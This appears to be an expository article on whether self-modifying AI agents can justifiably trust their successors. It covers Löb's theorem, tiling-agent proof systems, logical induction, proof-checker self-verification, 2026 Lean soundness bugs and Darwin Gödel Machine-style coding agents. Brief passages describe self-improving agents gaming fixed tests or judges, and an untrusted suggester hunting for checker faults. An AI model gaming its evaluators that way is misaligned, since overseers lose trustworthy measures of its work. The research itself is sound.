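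Without a deadline or a penalty for delay, an agent with this design can procrastinate forever, even when T is sound. "Wait today and press the button tomorrow" is provably as good as "press the button today", so the agent may adopt it. The next day it may postpone the press again for the same reason. Requiring each new plan to be strictly better would prevent this in the button example, since all the plans have the same value.

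An agent of this kind can improve a great deal by looking for better plans, using a better suggester, or even replacing its verifier with a faster program, provided T proves that both programs accept exactly the same proofs. But a verifier that applies the original standard must still approve every important decision. Fallenstein and Soares want to allow more radical changes, such as a successor spread over many computers, with no single part that makes all the decisions. To approve such a successor, the present agent must either work out what the successor will do or argue that it will act well because it reasons correctly. The first is impractical if the successor is much more intelligent, and the Löbian obstacle affects the second.

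Limits chosen in advance can also provide guarantees about the changes an agent does make. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop in which each proposed change must pass a check before it takes effect. If the system is unbounded, no check can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case, but a suitably designed bounded system can provide such guarantees. The impossibility result uses methods related to Rice's theorem and concerns all possible changes, whereas the Löbian obstacle can block the general argument for a single harmless change.

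### Whether the agent needs proofs

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who took part in the 2013 conversation, thought requiring literal proofs was an extreme case. He suggested that a system could also use components that do not provide proofs, without accepting their output blindly. He did not want safety to rely entirely on theorem proving, and he cited the human brain as a robust system with no small central part that makes every decision.

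Yudkowsky replied that statistical tests guarantee only what they measure. If 1,000 trials come from the same distribution as the next one, their success is good evidence that the next will succeed. But an AI that rewrites itself or becomes far more intelligent may face conditions that none of the tests covered. He was willing to use statistical learning for components such as vision, but he wanted stricter standards for anything that controls how the system changes itself. Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligence would need much more safety work than existing systems, but did not agree that all of it had to rely on proofs.

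The two also disagreed about how far to trust statistical guarantees for complex systems. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with a real guarantee of 99.999%, but he did not believe testing could deliver even 90% for a superintelligence. If he is right, the Löbian obstacle affects one of the few methods that could make a long series of rewrites safe. But if testing and robust design can give enough confidence, an agent may never need to prove that its successor reasons correctly.

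The announcement of the tiling paper concedes that a realistic AI would work very differently from the paper's agents, but defends the simplified problem by comparing it with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from knowing how to build a strong chess computer, but someone who does not know even that is confused about the game. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that a precise model, even an unrealistic one, lets people identify exactly what it cannot do, as AIXI had done for earlier discussions of general AI. One commenter replied that there are so many possible AI designs, perhaps billions, that work on a single model is unlikely to be relevant.

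## Weaker forms of self-trust

To approve a successor by the general argument, T would have to prove that whatever T proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out. Several researchers have looked for a weaker form of self-trust that would still let an agent approve successors. The agent might trust a system other than its own, or trust a system only for certain kinds of claim. It might also use a notion weaker than truth, or probabilities instead of proofs. Any such remedy should let the agent keep approving successors for as long as it runs, and should avoid the procrastination paradox, in which an agent never presses a button because it proves each day that the button will get pressed later.

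### Descending systems

The simplest remedy, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the uniform reflection principle for T₀, T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle for T₁, and so on. All these systems are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove one exists.

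An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₆, because T₇ has the missing step of the argument as an axiom. The successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on for seven rewrites. The last agent uses T₀, which has no reflection axioms, so it can approve only changes it can justify in some other way.

Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the designers still have to choose the number in advance. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the agent that built it. An agent using T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but an agent using T₆ cannot. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory, but think it may lead to a better one.

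The procrastination paradox now causes only a short delay. Suppose the agent uses T₇ on the first day, and each day it waits, it hands control to a version that uses the next weaker system. The first version proves that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof in T₆ that the button will get pressed anyway. T₇ also proves that if T₆ proves the button will get pressed, then it will, so the agent can wait. The next six versions can reason the same way. The version on day eight uses T₀ and has no weaker system to hand over to, so it would face the same choice every day. Any such agent presses the button if its system is sound.

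### Endless sequences

In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each trusts the next, so an agent never reaches the end. The trust covers only some claims. For every n, Tₙ proves

for every k, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k),

provided that φ(k) has the form "for every m, ψ(k, m)" and a program can check ψ for any two given numbers. Löb's theorem does not apply, because no system in the sequence trusts itself. Each system does prove that the next is consistent, so an agent still gives up some theorems with every rewrite, but it can continue indefinitely.

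Many safety conditions have the required form. If a program can simulate the environment, it can check whether an AI has destroyed the world by time m. "The AI never destroys the world" then means that for every m, this check finds no disaster. "The button gets pressed on some day" does not have this form, because checking finitely many days can confirm it but never refute it.

A comparison of expected rewards does not seem to fit either, since it concerns two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares make it fit by discounting. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, with weights that have a finite total. An action is at least as good as the fallback if and only if the following holds for all m and n:

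(the action's weighted reward up to step m) + (all the weight after step m) ≥ (the fallback's weighted reward up to step n).

The left side includes the highest possible reward for the action after step m, and the right side includes no reward for the fallback after step n. If the inequality fails even under these assumptions, the action must be worse than the fallback.

If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an action that earns nothing in the first two steps and the full reward afterwards is worth 1/4. A fallback that earns the full reward in the first step and nothing afterwards is worth 1/2. With m = 2 and n = 1, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1/2, so the inequality shows that the action is worse. If the weights, their total and the expected rewards are all computable fractions, a program can check every case. An agent that uses Tₙ can then prove that if a later version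 proves such a comparison in Tₙ₊₁, the comparison is true.

These agents cannot procrastinate forever, because all the systems are sound. If an agent waits because it has proved that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button, then waiting is at least as good.

The paradox also suggests why the trust has to be limited. Suppose each system had an axiom that let it trust the next for claims of the form "on some day, this happens". An agent that uses Tₙ on day n could then prove every day that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a correct proof that the button will get pressed. It would wait every day and never press the button, so the systems would be unsound.

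### Model polymorphism

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar described another approach, model polymorphism, a technique for verifying programs that replace themselves. It assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and builds on a reflection principle that they implemented in the theorem prover HOL4.

A simplified version in set theory shows how such a technique can work. Let L(n) be the statement that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Suppose an agent installs a new program q only if ZFC proves

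for every n, if L(n), then q causes no disaster in its first n steps.

If the agent's other actions are harmless, ZFC can prove the same statement about the agent itself, by induction on n. The case n = 0 is trivial. For the next case, assume L(n + 1), and suppose the agent spends its first step installing q. (If it keeps its own code instead, the previous case covers the remaining n steps.)

1. Take the n + 1 smallest inaccessible cardinals. The largest of them gives a model of ZFC, which is a collection of sets in which everything ZFC proves is true. The other n cardinals belong to this model, so L(n) is true in it.
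2. ZFC proves the required statement about q, so that statement is also true in the model. In the model, then, q causes no disaster in its first n steps.
3. A run of n steps is a finite computation, which has the same result inside the model and outside it. So q really does cause no disaster in its first n steps.
4. Together with the harmless first step, this makes n + 1 steps without a disaster.

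This argument does not give ZFC the principle that Löb's theorem forbids. From a proof about q and the assumption L(n + 1), ZFC can prove only that q is safe for n steps, not n + 1. The agent uses the other step to install q.

All the successors can use ZFC and the same criterion, so the proof system does not have to get weaker with each successor. But the designers need L(n) to be true for every n before they can conclude that no disaster will ever happen, and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove even L(1). The criterion also covers only what happens within n steps. It can express that a button gets pressed by a given deadline, but not that it gets pressed eventually, so the version of the paradox without a deadline does not arise.

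### Assertible instead of true

Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which does not have to be a proof in any particular system. He adds a predicate for "assertible" to the language of arithmetic, with these axioms:

- "A and B" is assertible if and only if A and B are both assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible if and only if A is assertible or B is.
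- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible if and only if A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, then "for some n, A(n)" is assertible.
- If "if A, then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this principle capture.

The predicate can apply to sentences that contain it. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, so he does not assume that a sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

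Let S be a formal system that contains PA, and let S⁺ be S with these axioms and one more, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. S⁺ then proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. The extra axiom states this for the other axioms, and capture gives it for the extra axiom itself. Modus ponens preserves assertibility, so by induction every line of every proof in S⁺ is assertible.

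S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like other systems of this kind, it proves that, for every number g, it can prove that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the third axiom, so is the general statement that no g codes such a proof. T could not make this last inference with provability alone.

Weaver then lets a machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. This solves all four of his cases of blocked trust, including the two that remained unsolved when the machine accepted only "A is provable" as permission. For instance, the machine can derive "A is assertible" from "A, or A has a proof".

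### Why "assertible" does not give "true"

S⁺ has no axiom that if A is assertible, then A. Weaver leaves it out because it would guarantee the validity of all justifications at once, including those that use the axiom itself. Adding it would also lead to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So S⁺ proves "not L". With the extra axiom, "if L is assertible, then L" and "not L" together imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L and so contradicts "not L".

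Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, S⁺ does not prove any false sentence of arithmetic. It also does not prove that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. So a machine that accepts assertibility as permission to act does not act on arithmetical falsehoods, provided S is sound.

Consistency is not enough. If S is PA plus the false axiom "not Con(PA)", then S⁺ is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 has a proof and is therefore assertible.

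The theorem that all theorems are assertible is also less informative than it looks. Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of S⁺ if we count every sentence as assertible. The axioms therefore allow even 0 = 1 to be assertible, and if S is consistent, S⁺ cannot prove of any sentence that it is not assertible. The assurance comes from Weaver's proof about S⁺, which assumes that S is sound.

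### A chain of agents that use assertibility

To let an agent activate a successor that acts independently, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for each n. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the axioms can hold together, so adding all of them does not create a contradiction.

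The first agent acts only if it proves that its action makes the goal's achievement assertible κ₁ times. A statement is twice assertible if it is assertible that the statement is assertible. The second agent follows the same rule with κ₂ in place of κ₁, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent can prove that the second will act only on such a proof, and that whatever the second proves is assertible. So if the first agent also knows that the second will act, the goal's achievement is assertible κ₂ + 1 times, as the first agent's rule requires. The second agent can activate a third in the same way, and the chain can continue forever with every agent using the same formal system.

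Weaver does not discuss procrastination here, but his criteria do not seem to prevent it. Activating the next agent counts as doing something, so every agent in the chain could do only that, each with a valid proof, and the goal would never be achieved. The theorem about false sentences does not rule this out, because it covers only an ordinary number of repetitions of "assertible", and κ₁ is not an ordinary number. Weaver says that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions of endless chains also have a nonstandard flavour, and he suspects that this is unavoidable without changing the problem.

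### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proofs with probabilities in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They consider a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention P. Their reflection principle is that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". So P describes itself correctly to any degree of precision, but not exactly. They proved that such a P exists.

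The difference between "any degree of precision" and "exactly" prevents a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1".

1. Suppose P(G) were less than 1, for example 0.8. By the reflection principle, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) lies between 0.7 and 0.9". It would then also give probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", which is equivalent to G. So P(G) would be 1, not 0.8.
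2. P(G) is therefore 1, and P gives probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1".
3. P also gives probability 1 to "P(G) is more than 0.9", "P(G) is more than 0.99" and so on. None of these contradicts "P(G) is less than 1".

If the principle required exact values, P would also have to give probability 1 to "P(G) equals 1", which contradicts line 2.

T cannot prove its own consistency, but P gives ⊥ probability 0 and gives probability 1 to the statement that P(⊥) is less than 0.01. Löb's argument does not apply to P because no probability threshold for "provable" meets all the derivability conditions. If "provable" means "has probability exactly 1", D1 fails, since P(G) is 1 but P gives probability 0 to "P(G) equals 1". If "provable" means "has probability above 0.99", D2 fails, because errors add up. When "if φ, then χ" and φ each have a probability just over 0.99, the probability of χ may be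 just over 0.98.

But G is false, because P(G) is 1, so P gives probability 1 to a false sentence. P is certain that P(G) is below 1 by at least 1/n for some n, yet it rules out each particular n. Similarly, PA plus "not Con(PA)" proves that a proof of a contradiction in PA exists, yet it rules out each particular candidate. This kind of error fits the procrastination paradox, which this system does not escape. In that paradox, an agent believes that the button will get pressed on some day, although no particular day is the right one.

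No program can compute P. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) gives another reason why constructions like this do not solve the problem of trust. They assume a kind of computation that can look ahead to the result of any computation, including its own, so they do not show how an agent could trust a successor it cannot predict.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. One can think of these probabilities as market prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ turns out to be true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The process is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

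Garrabrant and his colleagues prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, if we assume today that the price of φ on some later day will be above p, then φ should have a probability of at least about p today under that assumption. If the market kept violating this rule, a trader could repeatedly buy φ for less than p on that assumption and sell it later at the higher price, profiting without limit. They also prove that today's expectation of a quantity is approximately today's expectation of its later expectation.

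Both theorems concern sequences of sentences, one for each day. The errors shrink to zero over time, but the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day.

The self-trust theorem also needs a blurred threshold. Let φ be the sentence "the later price of φ will be below 50 cents". If we assume the later price will be above 50 cents, then φ is false and should have probability 0, not 0.5. The theorem avoids this problem by giving little weight to prices only just above the threshold. For sentences like φ, the price settles so close to 50 cents that this case gets almost no weight.

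Suppose a logical inductor starts from PA, and PA is consistent. The probability it assigns to Con(PA) then converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain of Con(PA). But it does learn to expect bounded consistency. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA proves no contradiction in at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, even if f grows too fast for anyone to check all those proofs. The inductor does this without proving any reflection principle, so Löb's theorem does not rule this out.

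These results concern an agent's beliefs, not which successors it would approve. They alone do not rule out procrastination, because they only require today's confidence to match the confidence expected later. An agent could be confident every day that the button will eventually be pressed, and never press it. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction but does not state it.

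### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever prefer rewriting itself to leaving its later choices alone. This replaces the question of whether an agent can prove that its successor is safe.

Many agents have an incentive to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees refuses. Such an agent should therefore rewrite itself before the flip, if it can, into one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this incentive. A UDT agent chooses the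 action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent does not strictly prefer any policy that includes rewriting itself, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. This is because for any policy with rewrites, some policy without them leads to the same behaviour, and so to the same utility. But this agent settles every future choice in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

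UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. The agent could gain by rewriting itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

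A second theorem rules this out by assuming the agent has no such coordination problems. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent believes its decisions are good. Their third theorem replaces this assumption and makes the agent reason about how it decides. The theorem has five assumptions, which we can illustrate with a robot that could rewrite its response to a red light.

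- Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further rewrite.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewriting the response to "stop" is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it, given that the robot will stop at the light anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best combination of a present action and a specific response to the light. The robot expects at least as much utility from choosing only the present action and leaving the response to its own later calculation of the best combination.
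- Action Coordination: the robot is certain that the response in the best combination is also the one that looks best when it considers the light by itself.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the robot is certain that it will choose its response by the UDT 1.0 rule, although it may not know which response that will be.

The theorem is that under these assumptions, no rewrite has higher expected utility than the best action that is not a rewrite. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that a rewrite is worth no more than the best combination. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the best combination is worth no more than a good present action followed by the response that the robot's own calculation picks. The last two assumptions guarantee that the robot will choose this response without a rewrite.

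Here the agent never moves to a weaker system, so it doesn't run out of levels of trust. But the theorem covers only rewrites of a single response. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be relaxed considerably, though not completely for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. The agent has to know how good its best later action will be, or overestimate it, even if it does not know which action that is. A chess player would have to know the value of the next move before finding the move. Since overestimates are allowed, an agent that is too optimistic about its later choices can meet the assumption more easily than a realistic one. The theorem therefore shows when an agent will not modify itself, but it does not show that the agent's trust in itself is justified or rule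 out procrastination.

The theorem also has little bearing on improvements. Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent that could approve a more intelligent successor, but the agents in the third theorem have no use for one because they already expect their later calculations to achieve the best possible result. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

### Later work on the theorem

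*Communication & Trust*, a follow-up paper from 2025, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation and drops the idea that rewrites are a special class of actions that always work. This description comes from Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), which calls the paper an incremental improvement.

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the strongest assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax. Its first result, which is easy to verify, is that if this assumption fails by at most ε, the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The error carries through unchanged because the proof uses the assumption only once. The manuscript also claims that, under several further conditions, the average preference for a rewrite tends to zero for an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from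 the results.

Even if this second claim is correct, an average may not be good enough. The agent could still strongly prefer a rewrite on rare occasions, and a single permanent rewrite can end the series of choices that the average covers.

Combining these theorems with logical induction is harder. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so an agent has little reason to follow the commitments it would have made at the start. Demski and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to define UDT for logical inductors produced neither a good version of UDT nor a tiling theorem. They conjecture that extra coherence conditions on the probabilities would make such a theorem possible.

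In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in solutions built around Löb's theorem, because the probabilistic results look strong enough and less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system is safe than require a proof for each action. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, describes a more recent project on its page *Abram Demski*. The project drops the updateless setting and studies when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI.

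## Proof checkers and self-improving programs in practice

Engineers have run into this limit with two kinds of working software, proof assistants and self-improving coding agents. Proof assistants check proofs line by line, down to the axioms. Researchers have used them to verify the assistants' own checkers, adding an axiom when they need one. Self-improving coding agents rewrite their own code, and the people who build them have mostly stopped relying on proofs.

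### Errors in the rules and errors in the code

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), a logic whose variables can stand for functions as well as objects. It has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and a kernel of about 400 lines of code implements them. Only the kernel can create a theorem, so a mistake elsewhere in the program may make a proof fail but should not produce a false theorem.

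Two things can go wrong in such a kernel. In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, gave an example of each from earlier versions of HOL:

- A rule was unsound. Users could define a constant by a formula that mentioned a type α, even if the constant itself did not. Suppose c means "all objects of type α are equal". If α is a type with one object, c is true. If α is the type of truth values, c is false. So "true" equals "false", even if the code implements the rule perfectly.
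- The code did not follow a sound rule. Take a function that ignores its input, a truth value named x, and returns some fixed object of type α that is also named x. The rules allow α to become the type of truth values, but the code must then rename one of the two x's. Without the renaming, the function returns its input.

To rule out the second kind of error, we have to prove that the program accepts only what the rules allow. This statement is about what a program does with strings, so T may well prove it about its own checker. Ruling out the first kind requires proving Con(T), the statement that the rules never lead to a contradiction.

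### Verifying HOL Light in HOL Light

Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so he proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model, a collection of sets in which every theorem is true. HOL starts with two types, truth values and individuals, and forms a new type for the functions between any two types. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual, so every type is finite. For example, there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those 4 functions to truth values. HOL has an infinite set that can hold all of these types, so it can define the model and check that each rule preserves truth.

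With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values form a larger set, the functions from that set to truth values form a still larger one, and so on without end. The model needs a set larger than all of these. HOL cannot prove that such a set exists, but axiom I states that one does. Standard set theory also proves that one exists, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom, but adding it makes the verifying system stronger than the verified one.

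The result without the axiom of infinity is still useful. According to Harrison, almost all the coding errors in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and such errors lead to a contradiction with or without that axiom.

*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) shows where the extra axiom becomes necessary. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a related proof assistant, and adds infinity to the verified logic in two ways. The first is an endless list of sentences: "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3 individuals" and so on. Isabelle/HOL proves the whole list consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a finite model makes those true. The second is a single axiom, which says that some function from individuals to individuals gives different outputs for different inputs but never outputs at least one individual. No finite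 model satisfies this axiom, and proving it consistent requires a larger universe of sets.

PA also proves that each of its finite fragments is consistent, but it cannot combine these results into a proof of its own consistency. The results can be combined here because one definition of truth covers all the finite models, whereas PA needs increasingly complex truth formulas for larger fragments.

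Harrison's model left out HOL's rules for definitions and only approximated some features of the programming language. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and proved that a kernel written in CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical meaning and a verified compiler, follows HOL's rules. This work closed a gap that Hales describes in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). HOL Light's original language allowed text to change after its creation, so someone could edit a theorem after the kernel had approved it. In their soundness proof, Kumar and colleagues replaced Harrison's axiom with an explicit assumption that a large enough universe exists.

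A faulty checker might also accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought an error that nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to appear in this proof, and he pointed out that Isabelle/HOL could recheck the proof with different code. Hales reports that two more proof assistants have rechecked it. Rechecking guards against coding errors, but all these assistants use much the same logic, so their agreement is not evidence that the logic is consistent.

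### Lean and Rocq

Lean is a proof assistant with a more complicated logic, and its standard kernel is a C++ program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, but takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. Because the checker is a Lean program, people can prove theorems about it in Lean. As first steps, Carneiro formally defined Lean's rules and established some links between the rules and the code. Even a finished proof would show only that the code follows the rules, not that the rules are consistent, which Lean can prove only with an added assumption.

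The MetaRocq project did similar work for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq. Its members used Rocq to define the core of Rocq's rules, write a checker and prove that the checker agrees with the rules. They took as an axiom that every computation the rules permit terminates. In Rocq a proof is also a program, and a proof of a contradiction that finished running would produce a value of a type that has no values. The axiom therefore implies that the rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving the axiom.

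### Recent errors in Lean

In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems, often with the help of AI.

On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) reported a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The error let a malicious program running alongside the kernel obtain a proof of any statement. It did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

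Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian. The kernel had skipped part of its type checking for certain nested type definitions. Comparator also failed to catch this error.

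In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a function that cuts out parts of a text and lies outside the kernel. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

All three were coding errors, and none shows that Lean's rules are unsound. Proving Con(T) would not have prevented them, but proving that the code follows the rules should have caught the two in the kernel.

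Two proof checkers are unlikely to fail together by accident, but someone looking for errors can construct a proof that exploits a different fault in each. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the Collatz disproof, although it did not have the fault behind it. Lean's notes on the fix (2026) explain that Kumar had exploited an unrelated error in Nanoda within the same proof.

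Mathematicians try to prove things they believe, so they rarely hit an error in a proof checker by chance. Harrison relies on this when he argues that an unnoticed error was unlikely to affect his proof. Hutter's programs p\* and M, which act on proofs, instead go through every string up to some length or without limit. If their checkers accepted a false proof of a contradiction in that range, the programs would find it, and M could then give wrong answers, as it could if T were inconsistent. The untrusted suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's model might search for such a fault deliberately.

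### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber returned to the Gödel machine with Bas Steunebrink in 2012, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that a feasible implementation "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents". The agents it describes do not wait for a proof that a rewrite is useful, so they do not implement the original design.

In the best known of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proofs because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their example is a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model behind the agent was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond to a new tool. This difficulty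 is unrelated to Löb's theorem, because the proofs fail before the agent has to consider whether T is sound.

The DGM starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model never changes. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working descendants have the best chances, but every agent has some chance.
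2. Let the parent examine the logs of its own test runs, propose an improvement and make the change in a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on coding tasks, beginning with 10 and continuing with more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems to fix in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite the agents.

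| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

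The changes were practical. The best agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They also attempted a task several times and used a language model to choose among the attempts.

Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so better agents did not lead to better changes. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full DGM beat both on both benchmarks. But a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The DGM also could not improve all of itself, because the procedure for choosing parents was fixed.

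### Problems with the benchmarks

The scores on the 50 Polyglot tasks are probably too high. The first agent did about equally well on these and on the full benchmark, but the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks and only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agent that scores highest on 50 tasks was probably lucky on some of them or suits those tasks unusually well.

SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to have more serious faults. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspected that language models had seen the benchmark in training, but used it because people had filtered out the unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that confirmed this suspicion for some of the problems, according to the news site The Decoder. The audit also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

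These faults make the absolute scores unreliable, but they affect the comparison between the first and the best agent less, because both used the same language model and so had the same memory of the tasks. The gains with a different model and on a different benchmark are also hard to explain by memory alone, so they are better evidence of real improvement than the 50.0% score, though the gain from Polyglot to SWE-bench is small.

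### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM's designers assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), by Wang and colleagues, measures the ability to self-improve more directly, by judging an agent on the results of all its descendants, which they call its clade. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (56.7%). With so few tasks, chance alone could easily move the score by 6 percentage points.

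Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of this measure for every candidate could simulate the Gödel machine. The connection makes sense because Schmidhuber's target theorem also counts the gains from all later rewrites. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates the measure from the descendants it has tested so far, and the theorem doesn't cover decisions based on that estimate.

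*Hyperagents* (2026) also extends the DGM, by letting agents edit the previously fixed procedure that proposes changes. In all these systems, agents cannot change the tests, which serve as a fixed verifier. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the disadvantages of a fixed verifier. Agents may reach the maximum score, exploit a judge's biases or find ways to score well without doing the task. The paper's system also searches for better evaluators, but a new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers, and this check does not depend on any evaluator.

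### What tests and proofs can each establish

A test can provide evidence about things that T has no axioms for, such as how a language model uses a new tool. It runs the actual program on the actual hardware, so it can reveal that an axiom about them is false. It can also support claims that T cannot prove, such as the claim that M always gives the same answers as p0.

A finite number of tests can miss rare failures. A program that fails once in 100 cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row, and this calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests. The DGM's tests measured how well an agent fixed code, but not what its descendants would do after many more rewrites or whether it had harmful behaviors that the tasks did not trigger.

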